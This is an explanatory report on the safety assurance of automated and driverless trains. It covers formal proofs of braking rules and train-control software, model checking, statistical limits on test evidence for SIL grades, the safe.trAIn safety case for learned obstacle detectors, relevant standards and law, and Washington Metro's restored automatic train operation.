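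The partners presented the results on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). They had equipped two trains, but only one ran without a driver. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the partners' handbook for the InnoTrans trade fair, explains that a Siemens Mireo drove itself from a siding to a platform at Siemens's test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. The other train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, tested a Bosch detector in shadow mode, meaning it watched the track but did not control the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that a qualified driver drove this train on every trip on the public network because it is not authorised to run without one.

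Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* calls the project proof that fully automated driving is feasible on open railways, but gives no number of test runs, missed obstacles or false alarms. The driverless runs show that the parts work together at low speed on a test track, but not that the train could carry passengers on an open line. The task deliberately excluded crowded doorways, fires and evacuations.

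Siemens also states that the train automatically enters a safe state if anything malfunctions. Stopping is nearly always safe for an empty train near a depot, but for a full train in a tunnel it would bring back the problem of 1972 unless the processing module could detect a fire and keep the train moving. The designers would then have to decide what the train should do if the obstacle detector raised an alarm during a fire. If only 1 alarm in 101 is real, stopping would usually be wrong, but a train that kept going after a real alarm might hit someone or derail inside the tunnel.

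In AutomatedTrain, a train that has braked for an object sends the position and other details to the control centre, where staff decide whether to restart it. The partners reason that a person can currently get the train moving again faster and more reliably than their system can. On a network whose trains cover 50,000 km a day, the example's false alarm rate would mean that staff had to assess 50 false alarms a day, but a real obstacle only every other day. The controllers in Washington stopped treating each track-circuit alarm as a warning when they received thousands a week. Fifty a day is far fewer, but if 100 out of 101 are false, staff may well start to release trains without looking closely.

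## Mathematical proof of train control software

If control room staff restart a train hastily, automatic train protection (ATP) should still stop it before the end of its movement authority. This only works if the ATP software is free of serious errors. Testing can't establish that, because a train can approach a stopping point at any speed and from any distance, and engineers can try only some of the combinations. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but it applies to a written description of the train and its software, which may differ from the real ones.

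### The B method on Paris Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998. Its supplier, Matra Transport International, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which programmers prove a program correct while they write it. The method has four steps, shown here for a much simplified program that decides which track sections trains may enter:

1. **Abstract model.** The programmer describes the data as mathematical sets and states an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. One set contains the occupied sections and another contains the sections that a train has permission to enter. The invariant is that no section is in both sets.
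2. **Proof obligations.** For each operation, a software tool generates statements to prove, mainly that the invariant still holds afterwards if it held before. When a train enters a section, the program adds that section to the occupied set, so it also has to remove it from the permitted set. A programmer who forgets the removal can't complete the proof.
3. **Refinement.** The programmer replaces the sets with something a computer can store, such as a list with a yes or no for each section, and writes loops that search the list. New obligations require the detailed version to do only what the abstract one allows. If a loop stops one section too early, the proof fails, although a test would pass if the last section happened to be empty.
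4. **Generated code.** When the model contains only instructions that a computer can carry out, a translator turns it into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

Line 14's software is usually reported as over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, gives 150,000 lines of Ada, possibly because he counts more of the software. He heads the reliability and safety division at RATP, which operates the Métro. He says the project used B for all the vital software, meaning software whose failure could endanger people. His diagram classes the stopping target for automatic train operation (ATO) as non-vital, so this claim does not cover how well the train drives within its limits.

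Software did much of the proof and coding for a later driverless line, the shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) lists 43,600 proof obligations for 158,000 lines of Ada. The prover handled 89 percent of them at its lowest setting, and people had to guide the proofs of 1,400, or about 3 percent. Software also generated 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B from the more abstract parts.

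Reportedly, nobody found a bug in Line 14's proved software after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims more than 25 years of reliability and quotes an RATP manager who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". "Almost perfect" is a weaker claim than "no bugs", and CLEARSY sells the tool that supports the method.

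It is hard to say how many errors the proofs prevented, because there is no comparable line whose software the same team wrote without B. The software runs on a specially coded processor that detects hardware faults, so the hardware also contributes to safety. The proofs assume that the list of occupied sections is correct. If a track circuit fails to detect a train, as at Fort Totten, the program can satisfy its invariant and still let another train enter an occupied section.

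### Proving a braking rule

A proof that a train will stop in time has to cover the train's motion as well as its software. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel gave such a proof for a simplified model of ETCS. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about computers controlling physical processes.

Suppose a train moves at speed v, can brake at rate b and has a distance d left before the end of its movement authority. The invariant is

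v² ≤ 2bd

While the train brakes, its speed v falls by b every second, so v² changes at the rate 2v × (−b), or −2bv. The remaining distance d shrinks at the rate v, so 2bd changes at the rate 2b × (−v), which is also −2bv. Both sides of the inequality v² ≤ 2bd fall at the same rate, so if it holds when braking begins, it holds until the train stops. When d = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so the train cannot still be moving.

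For example, a train at 20 m/s with 220 metres left and a braking rate of 1 m/s² starts with 400 on the left side of the inequality and 440 on the right. After ten seconds of braking, it is moving at 10 m/s with 70 metres left, which gives 100 and 140. It stops with 20 metres to spare. Platzer and Quesel also prove that a train that violates the inequality will overrun even under full braking.

Accelerating is riskier, because the controller makes a new decision only once per control cycle. If the cycle lasts ε seconds and the train accelerates at rate A throughout, it covers vε + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε. The invariant must still hold at that point:

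(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(d − vε − Aε²/2)

Rearranging this gives Platzer and Quesel's condition for continuing to accelerate:

d ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With v = 20 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the train needs about 220 metres: 200 to brake from 20 m/s, 10 for the half second of acceleration, and 10 more because the train then brakes from a higher speed. Feng and colleagues' shield uses the same condition, rearranged.

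The rest of the proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start of the journey, and every permitted command preserves it for one cycle, so it holds after any number of cycles. The proof uses symbols instead of specific numbers, so it covers every train and control cycle that meets its assumptions. KeYmaera completed the main safety proof in about four minutes without human guidance.

Platzer and Quesel's first model, based on the informal ETCS specification, was unsafe. It did not specify how early braking had to begin, and it let the control centre change a movement authority in ways that no train could obey, for example by telling a train to stop within 100 metres when it needed 200. The proof succeeded only after they added conditions to prevent both problems. This shows that a failed proof can expose a missing requirement before anyone builds the system, although it isn't evidence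 that real ETCS trains were unsafe, because the first model was a deliberately bare outline.

They also proved a version in which wind, friction or other disturbances change the acceleration by up to u. The formula then uses b − u for braking and A + u for acceleration. In the example above, a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² raises the required distance from 220 to 245 metres. The proof allows the disturbance to vary constantly but assumes that it stays below b. A train that does not slow down at all on slippery rails, as at Talerddig, violates that assumption.

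### Slopes, air brakes and resistance

Freight trains are harder to model. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (2022), Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer used a more detailed model from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, which also funded the research. They warn that a controller with a valid safety proof can become unsafe if the proof ignored slopes or the time air brakes take to build up force.

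| Effect | Simplest verified controller | More efficient versions |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Assumes the steepest downhill allowed anywhere on the railway | Use the slope under the train and limit how much it can change in one control cycle |
| Air brakes, which build up force gradually | Gives them no credit and relies on the braking available immediately | Calculate how their force grows |
| Friction in curves | Ignores it | Count part of it |
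| Resistance, which grows with speed | Ignores it | Count an approximation of it |

The simplest controller can safely ignore friction and resistance because both help the train to stop, but it must account for slopes. A freight train travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 0.3 m/s² stops in 667 metres on level track. A 1 percent downhill slope reduces its braking by about 0.1 m/s² and lengthens the stop to about 990 metres. Air brakes also lengthen the stop, because the change in air pressure takes time to travel along the train. If the braking force builds up steadily over ten seconds, the train needs about 100 metres more to stop on level track.

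Assuming the worst about everything makes trains brake too early, so Kabra and colleagues refined the controller in stages and proved each version safe. One difficulty was that the amount the slope can change in the next cycle depends on how far the train will travel, which depends on its speed, which in turn depends on the slope. They resolved this circularity by first calculating a crude upper limit on speed from the steepest slope, then using that limit to get a better estimate of the slope.

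With resistance included, the exact formula for the train's speed contains trigonometric functions, and no algorithm can determine the truth of every statement about such formulas. Kabra and colleagues replaced the formula with a polynomial, for which such algorithms exist, and proved that the approximation errs on the safe side. This holds only while the train can still gain speed against the resistance, so the controller otherwise uses a more cautious formula.

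*Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, a short 2023 account of the same work, reports that the train never ran past the end of its authority in any simulated scenario. Since the proofs already cover overruns in the model, the simulations are more useful for showing how far short of the target the train stops. The paper also describes software that automatically turns the proved model into working code, but notes a gap between the research and what industry would find useful. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no trial on a track.

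### Model checking

A model checker is a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that leads there, which is often the quickest way to understand an error. According to Bonvoisin, RATP began using model checking in 2001, when it started to renew its interlockings, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes. Interlockings suit this method because their points and track sections have only a few possible states each.

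The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Thirty track sections that can be clear or occupied and twenty sets of points with two positions have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Checking them one by one at a million per second would take 36 years. Model checkers shorten the search by handling many similar states together, but they can still run out of memory.

A deductive proof, like the one for the braking rule, avoids the search and can cover infinitely many speeds and distances, but someone usually has to find an invariant first. Model checkers need less guidance, but according to Platzer and Quesel, model checkers for physical systems need specific numbers for most quantities. A checker might find that a train overruns at 20 m/s with 215 metres left, but engineers would still have to work out the general rule that prevents every such overrun.

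### Computing a safe driving strategy

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in a Moving Block Railway System*, Basile, ter Beek and Legay (2020) use software to work out the driving rules as well as check them. In a moving-block system, as with CBTC, a train's authority follows the train ahead. Basile and colleagues treat driving as a game against an opponent that controls delays in radio messages. Alshiekh and colleagues also use a game for shields. The tool Uppaal Stratego removes every choice that could let the train exceed its authority, and the remaining choices form the safe strategy.

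The train had 20 units of track to cover, and each new authority allowed it to move up to five units. Without a strategy, the train exceeded its authority in about 12 percent of simulated runs. The tool found a safe strategy in seven seconds, and model checking confirmed that a train following this strategy could never exceed its authority.

A second check showed that the train might never arrive, because the safe strategy also allowed it to stay where it started. In simulations, the train reached its destination within 500 time units in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Basile and colleagues attribute most of the failures to long message delays. They then used reinforcement learning to choose the fastest of the safe options, which cut the average time from 338 to 331 units.

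These percentages are estimates from statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and counts how often something happens. This method can handle larger models than an exhaustive search. The safety result came from an exhaustive search, for which Basile and colleagues had to simplify the model heavily. In each step the train either moves one unit or stays put, so it has no braking distance. Even so, when each authority allowed up to ten units of movement, doubling the length of the route made the search run out of memory.

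In *Safe and Time-Optimal Control for Railway Games*, Karra, Larsen and colleagues used the same tool to control signals and points. They computed every way of operating them without a collision, then used reinforcement learning to pick a fast one.

### Proofs for learned controllers

The braking proof covers every controller that accelerates only when the condition allows it. Engineers can therefore turn the condition into a monitor, a type of shield, for a learned controller. Kabra and colleagues propose using their verified models this way too.

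Feng and colleagues contrast a proved formula with shields that compute safe commands automatically. Some of these shields store an answer in advance for every possible state, which becomes impractical for detailed models. Others calculate while the train is running, but most look only a limited time ahead. With a proved formula, experts do the difficult work beforehand, and the guarantee has no time limit. The guarantee also holds for a neural network of any size, because the proof does not depend on how the network chooses its commands.

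The alternative is to prove something about the network itself. Suppose a tiny network receives the speed v and the remaining distance d and calculates

h₁ = max(0, d − 11v)

h₂ = max(0, 11v − d)

command = 0.05h₁ − 0.15h₂

where a command of −1 or lower means full braking. Consider all speeds from 19.8 to 20 m/s and all distances from 200 to 210 metres. With the values used earlier, the train can still stop anywhere in this range but is too close to accelerate. A proof should therefore show that the network always brakes.

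Across the range, 11v is between 217.8 and 220, so h₁ is zero and h₂ is between 7.8 and 20. The command is therefore between −3 and −1.17, which means the network brakes fully for all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance in the range.

This was easy because h₁ stayed at zero and h₂ stayed above it. If a unit can be either zero or positive within the range, the verifier may have to consider both cases. Ten such units can produce 1,024 combinations, and fifty can produce about a thousand trillion. The verifier can rule out many of these without examining them, but the task still tends to get harder as the network grows. To prove that a whole journey is safe, the verifier also has to combine the network with the train's motion over many cycles, and small uncertainties in each cycle can add up.

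Driving networks have few inputs; Zhao's controller, for example, received only position, speed and running time. An obstacle detector, by contrast, receives an image with perhaps a million pixels. Nobody can write a formula that separates every image of a child from every image of a cardboard box, so there is no complete statement to prove about the detector.

For driving, a monitor seems more practical because its proof remains valid when developers retrain the network, whereas a proof about the network has to be redone. Direct verification could still help show that a controller brakes without constant intervention from the monitor. None of the learned train controllers described earlier came with a proof of this kind about its network.

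### Proving that the train arrives

A controller that never accelerates satisfies the braking theorem, so a safety proof needs a companion proof that the train can make progress. Platzer and Quesel proved that their train can reach any point on the track, provided that the trains ahead keep moving and the control centre extends the train's movement authority. This shows that their safety conditions still allow the train to travel.

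But the theorem guarantees only that some sequence of permitted choices reaches each point. It doesn't guarantee that every sequence does, or that a particular controller will choose one that does. If a learned controller keeps the train at the platform, the theorem is still true, because a different controller could have moved the train.

A stronger proof needs a rule that forces progress. Suppose a train has authority for all of a level 1,500-metre section, and its controller must accelerate whenever the speed is below 5 m/s and the monitor allows it. At 1 m/s², the train reaches 5 m/s after five seconds. The monitor allows at least that speed until about the last 20 metres. In between, the train covers at least five metres every second, so it reaches the last 20 metres within five minutes, whatever else the controller does.

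Five minutes is far too long for a metro timetable, but the guarantee rules out a train that never leaves. A higher minimum speed would give a better guarantee, as long as speed limits and other trains allow it. The proof also assumes that the motors work and that the train keeps its authority to move, which two trains blocking each other on a single track would not have.

### Whether the requirement is right

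A small difference in how engineers word the property to be proved can change what it permits. In Platzer and Quesel's model, a train at or beyond the end of its authority must not exceed the speed allowed there. If that speed is zero, a train standing 50 metres past the end, perhaps across a junction, satisfies the requirement. Their theorem still excludes this outcome, because it assumes that the train starts where it can stop in time. Kabra and colleagues require the train to stay short of the end, which is closer to what people mean. KeYmaera can check a proof of either requirement, but engineers have to decide which one a railway needs.

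Even the better wording covers only part of safety. Platzer and Quesel prove that trains cannot collide if each stays within its movement authority and no two authorities overlap. The control centre can prevent overlaps only if it knows where the rear of every train is. The theorem also does not cover a person on the track or a coat caught in a door. Engineers could add requirements for these, but no proof can show that the resulting list is complete, because that would require a formal statement of everything people want from the railway.

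Proof makes the assumptions behind a safety argument easier to review. Experts often explain why a system is safe by describing its design in detail, which can hide the few facts that the argument depends on. To complete a proof, they have to write those facts down. For the braking rule, these facts include the braking rate, the maximum acceleration, the length of the control cycle and the largest disturbance. Engineers can check these figures on a real train, including its braking rate on wet rails.

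## Testing, statistical evidence and approval before passengers are carried

Engineers need a few nights on a closed line to measure how well a train brakes on wet rails, but years to show that a whole automated railway is safe enough for passengers. Test runs supply only part of the evidence. Much of the rest has to come from how they designed the system, and that evidence is hard to produce when the system includes learned components.

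### From the laboratory to the first passengers

Practice varies between countries, but a new system typically goes through the following stages.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Problems with the objective it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis on paper | A missing safety function | A goal that nobody wrote down, such as helping passengers in a stopped train |
| Simulation | Errors in the program's logic | A late run that scores better than a punctual one |
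| Laboratory tests with the real computers | Slow responses, or a wrong reaction to a cut wire | Emergency rules that stop the train for trivial faults |
| Night running on the closed line | Poor radio coverage, sliding wheels, position errors | Accurate stops that are too rough for standing passengers |
| Trial running without passengers | Faults that appear only with many trains | Trains that keep time by delaying others |
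| Supervised service | Faults that passengers trigger, such as blocked doors | Weights that suit empty trains but not crowded ones |

Simulation is the easiest place to find a bad objective, because engineers can compare the scores of two runs before any train moves. In the laboratory, they connect the real on-board computer to a simulated train, so they can cut a wire or delay a radio message hundreds of times without risk. Night running tests trains on real track, but a line that closes for four hours on 250 nights a year gives each train at most 1,000 hours of testing.

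In trial running, the railway operates its full timetable with empty trains, and staff rehearse a stuck door, a failed train or an evacuation. Empty trains keep to the timetable more easily than crowded ones. If the timetable allows 30 seconds at each station but crowding stretches each stop to 40, a train would be 100 seconds late after ten stations. The more weight the controller gives to lateness, the harder it then drives to catch up. Trial running tests this behaviour only if staff hold the doors open on purpose.

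In supervised service, a driver or attendant travels with the passengers and can take over. Each takeover may prevent an accident, but it also keeps the railway from seeing what the system would have done, so the railway has to record every takeover and the reason for it. Shadow mode, which AutomatedTrain used for one of its detectors, can show whether a detector detects an obstacle, but not whether a driving objective is right, because the train never follows the system's commands.

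Throughout these stages, the developers assemble a safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An independent assessor looks for gaps in it, and the safety authority then decides whether to authorise that use, which can be narrow. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, point out that Rio Tinto satisfied Australia's rail safety regulator with a case for driverless ore trains, although the project had not solved every problem of watching an open track. The trains run through remote country, so the same argument would not work in a suburb.

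Demonstrators such as AutomatedTrain are far from being authorised to carry passengers, although Global Railway Review reports that the project has laid groundwork for standards and future approval.

### Service measures to check beside the safety ones

A safe train can still be useless, so operators should also set limits for service. They should write these limits down before trial running starts, when nobody yet has a reason to relax them. The table lists some proposed measures.

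| Measure | What a bad result may mean | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds late at each station | The objective values energy too highly | A longer timetable improves it without faster trains |
| Skipped stops and cancelled trips | The system recovers time at passengers' expense | Punctuality looks better if the railway leaves them out |
| Harsh braking per 1,000 km | The objective values comfort too little, or the detector raises false alarms | Runs with empty trains can dilute the average |
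| Interventions by automatic train protection (ATP) | The controller relies on ATP to slow it down | Very slow driving also keeps the count low |
| Takeovers by staff | The system cannot handle some ordinary situation | Staff may stop reporting routine ones |

These figures mean little without a comparison, ideally with drivers on the same line in the same season. For common events, a short trial is enough. Suppose a metro makes 20,000 station stops a day and drivers overrun the stopping mark once in 2,000 stops, or 70 times a week. If automatic driving doubles the rate, the weekly count rises to 140. Chance alone typically moves a count of 70 by about eight, so one week is enough to detect the increase.

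### Three hundred million hours without a failure

Dangerous failures are far too rare for this method. Safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest grade, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for each safety function. Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in t hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

If the failure rate λ were exactly at the limit of one per 100 million hours, a run of 300 million hours would be free of failures with probability e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A run that long without a failure therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below the limit. The general form is called the rule of three, which says that after t hours without a failure, the rate is below 3/t at the same confidence.

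A fleet of 100 trains running 18 hours a day accumulates 657,000 operating hours a year. The table shows how long the fleet would need to run for each grade.

| Grade | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5.5 months |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 years |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 years |
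| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 457 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the total required for SIL 4 to about 474 million hours, or 722 years. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the software in a way that could affect the function. If all 100 trains ran for every available night hour for a year, they would collect 100,000 hours, a third of what SIL 1 requires.

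Railways have usually relied on experience to judge safety. Hunter and colleagues found that rail professionals call a line safe after it has operated for a long time with few casualties. This can't work for a line that has not opened. Interviewees who had worked on new lines followed guidelines from earlier routes, and the industry updates those guidelines after incidents. That is reasonable when the new line resembles the old ones, but earlier routes provide no experience with learned obstacle detectors.

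### Why the design carries the argument

Engineers get around the 457 years by combining parts that they can test separately. Suppose two computers make the same calculation, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The train stops if their answers differ, so the pair is dangerous only if the second computer fails in the same way before the comparison exposes the first. Even if that took an hour, the rate would be

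2 × (1/100,000)² × 1 = 1 in 5 billion hours

This is 50 times better than SIL 4 requires, and engineers can support the figure for each computer with a few hundred thousand hours of testing. But the calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, and a programming error in both would make them give the same wrong answer.

For programming errors, the standards prescribe working methods that get stricter with each grade. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, review that code and check that their tests have exercised all of it. For the strictest grades they may add mathematical proof. These methods give reason to believe that few errors remain, though they do not measure a failure rate. Assessors accept this reasoning because they can inspect each step.

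Most of these steps don't work for a trained neural network. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes the difficulties, drawing on work in aviation by Dmitriev and colleagues. Nobody can say which of a network's millions of parameters makes it recognise a child, in the way a reviewer can point to the line of code that applies the brake, and reading the parameters doesn't reveal mistakes. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is nearly worthless, because a single random image can run almost all of it.

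To restore some of the link between requirements and tests, Thomas and Conrad favour a method from Schleiss and colleagues that divides the operating conditions into many small sets, such as "adult beside the track, dusk, light rain". Engineers can then check that the training data covers each set and test the detector under those conditions. There is still no accepted equivalent of code coverage. Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component on its own to reach only the lowest levels of assurance, so the system around it has to provide the rest.

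### A 1 percent target for missed obstacles

The most detailed attempt to build such an argument for railways is safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its partners included Siemens, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV companies, which assess technical safety. In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain that the partners wanted to show how to build a safety case for a driverless regional train, not to complete one. The partners did most of the testing in simulation because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange.

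A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so a failure rate per hour is an awkward target. The partners used the probability of failure on demand (PFD) instead, which is the share of dangerous obstacles that the system misses:

PFD = 1 − recall, where recall = detected / (detected + missed)

Their limit was 1 percent, which they derived from risk analysis and equated with SIL 2. Hinzen estimated the same error probability for human drivers in 1993. Zeller's keynote slides, *safe.trAIn* (2025), summarise the aim as "overall as good as driver".

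By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a miss are enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of obstacles. If it misses one, showing the same takes about 473 encounters. The encounters have to be independent, though, and 300 pictures of the same person walking along the track are closer to one encounter than to 300. It would take 100 trains at least three years to meet enough real obstacles.

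An overall miss rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a tenth of the people on the track are children at night, and the detector misses 8 percent of them but only 0.2 percent of everyone else. The average is just under 1 percent, so the detector would pass a 1 percent limit. Testing all 48 combinations of three light levels, four kinds of weather and four types of obstacle, with 300 encounters for each, would take 14,400 encounters.

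The 1 percent target counts only misses, so a detector that always reported an obstacle would meet it. The target should be paired with a limit on false alarms, since Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for these systems.

The definition of a "demand" matters just as much. If 70 of 100 people step onto the track too late for any train to stop, developers may exclude them and test the detector on the other 30. The detector could then score 99 percent on a railway where trains still hit most people who step in front of them. The target also leaves some risk among the cases that do count, because a fleet of 100 trains that each met one such obstacle a year would miss about one a year.

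### Operating conditions, data and redundant channels

The partners started by listing the conditions in which the train may operate, including weather, light, track layout and the things it might meet. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The domain determines which data the developers need for training, which situations they have to test and when the train must slow down or hand over to people. It is the D in the formula D, S ⊢ R, since the argument covers only trains that stay within it.

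Engineers have collected 22 ways in which a learned component can undermine safety. For each concern, they set specific goals, turn them into checkable requirements, and gather evidence that the requirements are met. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this method to a detector that finds the track in camera images, and treats wrong labels, artificial training images and lack of robustness as especially critical.

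Labelling errors can hide a detector's errors. People label the correct answer in each test image, and the test compares the detector's answers with these labels. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the images, but the labellers overlook 20 who are far away. If the detector misses the same 20 and finds everyone else, it scores 980 out of 980, although its real miss rate is 2 percent, twice the 1 percent limit. The partners' process therefore combines manual inspection of the labels with automatic checks.

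The design also sends information through different channels. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, feed several detectors, some learned and some conventional. A fusion program combines their results with a digital map, and separate monitors check for implausible output.

If two channels each miss 10 percent of obstacles and fail independently, both miss the same obstacle only 1 percent of the time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, relies on such independence to lower the risk of a missed obstacle. But fog can blind a camera and a lidar together. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen in fog, where each channel misses half the obstacles, and each misses 5.5 percent in clear weather. Testing each channel separately would still show a miss rate of about 10 percent. But even if the channels fail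 independently within each weather condition, both would miss the same obstacle about 2.8 percent of the time, nearly three times the original 1 percent.

The argument has five parts: testing, redundancy, a suitable development process, monitoring in operation, and evidence that the detector gives correct answers for the right reasons. To gather that evidence, the partners measured how much human-understandable concepts, such as "vehicle" or "person on the rails", influenced a network's answer. Zeller reports that both concepts had identical scores, which suggests that the network was responding to something in their common surroundings. If so, it had learned a proxy and might fail where the surroundings looked different.

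### What safe.trAIn could not show

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, are frank about the gaps. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the 22 concerns:

- Artificial images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detector.
- The detector may fail in rare combinations of conditions.
- It may misjudge how certain it is.
- Conditions on the railway may drift away from the training data.

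The first two undermine the plan to replace real encounters with simulated ones. If a detector finds 300 out of 300 simulated people, the rule of three bounds its miss rate only for simulated people. To extend the result to real people, engineers have to show that the detector responds to both in the same way, which they have not yet done.

The project's own accounts differ on how far it addressed uncertainty. Meller and colleagues write that a core principle of the design is for the system to estimate its uncertainty and pass the estimate on. Zeller calls this partially implemented, while Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address the topic. Perhaps they mean different things, since a design can include such estimates before anyone has shown that they are reliable.

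Neither Zeller's slides nor the paper with Schnitzer gives a measured miss rate to compare with the 1 percent. The project is therefore better evidence for its method of arguing for safety than for the safety of any detector. It did make the safety argument easier to maintain. Under the process outlined in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), each change to a network triggers new tests, and software revises the affected parts of the safety case. Experts still have to interpret some of the results, so the safety case can be up to date without anyone having assessed it.

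### Standards and law

Three European standards guide approval of railway control systems. EN 50126 covers a system from the first idea to its removal. EN 50129 sets out what a safety case for signalling electronics must contain. EN 50716, published in 2023 as the successor to EN 50128, covers software.

None of these standards explains how to approve a learned component. Meller and colleagues report that EN 50716 explicitly recommends against using AI, but Zeller and Schnitzer say that it only describes the challenges in general terms, in an annex. The safe.trAIn partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents, and found too little experience with most of them to recommend how to use them at a given SIL. They kept the structure of EN 50129 and added sections on AI. TÜV Rheinland, one of the project's assessors, sees no concrete standards or established development processes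 for learned perception.

*Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025), from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, announced two German specifications that the project produced. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 covers terminology, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 covers how to describe operating conditions. They help engineers and assessors understand each other, but neither sets a threshold that a system must meet to pass.

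International guidance on AI has moved from discouragement to caution. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that the general safety standard IEC 61508 advised against AI above SIL 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, instead sorts uses of AI by type of technology and role in the safety function. Meller and colleagues conclude from it that developers should split a complex task into parts and use conventional methods for as many as possible. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop a safety argument for AI, but according to Zeller and Schnitzer it does not specify the AI safety requirements.

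The EU's common safety method, Regulation 402/2013, offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find each of them difficult for learned perception. No accepted code of practice exists. Driverless metros are not a suitable comparison because they run in protected surroundings, and a comparison with human drivers needs better figures for how well drivers perform. Using explicit risk estimation, Braband and colleagues arrived at targets from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, so safety targets can differ a hundredfold.

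As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats main-line railways as a sector with its own safety law, so most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply to trains directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new rail rules. The rail interoperability law behind this arrangement excludes metros, so their position is less clear. Meller and colleagues had expected the Act's requirements to feed directly into development and approval.

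Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For main-line trains, these dates probably matter less than when the Commission revises the rail rules. Until then, a developer has to persuade an assessor under the common safety method.

### Washington's return to automatic driving

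When Washington's Metro opened 50 years ago, its trains could drive themselves with an operator on board. Metro switched off this automatic train operation (ATO) after the 2009 collision and had to get approval to use it again. Fortune reports that Metro restored ATO on the Red Line in 2024 and on the other lines in 2025.

Randy Clarke, Metro's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the fault behind the collision had nothing to do with the restored system, though he acknowledged that the crash had "paralyzed" Metro's plans for years. But ATO still relies on speed commands from the signalling system, so the case for switching it back on has to cover the track circuits too, even if ATO itself needed no repair. The independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission has overseen Metrorail since 2019 and can order trains out of service, as it did with more than half the fleet after a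 derailment in 2021.

Starting with one line limits the harm if something goes wrong and lets engineers compare that line with the others. Station overruns are a good measure to compare, because an overrun can leave doors beyond the platform and force the train to skip the stop. Suppose overruns on the Red Line rise from 20 to 30 a month after the change. If overruns also rise from 40 to 60 on the lines that operators still drive by hand, wet rails are a more likely cause than ATO. If the other lines stay at 40, engineers should look at how ATO brakes. The same comparison works for lateness and harsh braking, but only while some lines are still driven by hand.

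Metro officials recently advanced a plan that could let computers fully control the Red Line, though this would take years and still faces financial and technical hurdles. Each month of ATO with operators adds evidence about stopping accuracy and punctuality, but much less about smoke, trapped coats or people on the track, because operators still deal with those. Metro can learn more from these months by recording each time an operator steps in, since a driverless train would have to handle the same situation alone.
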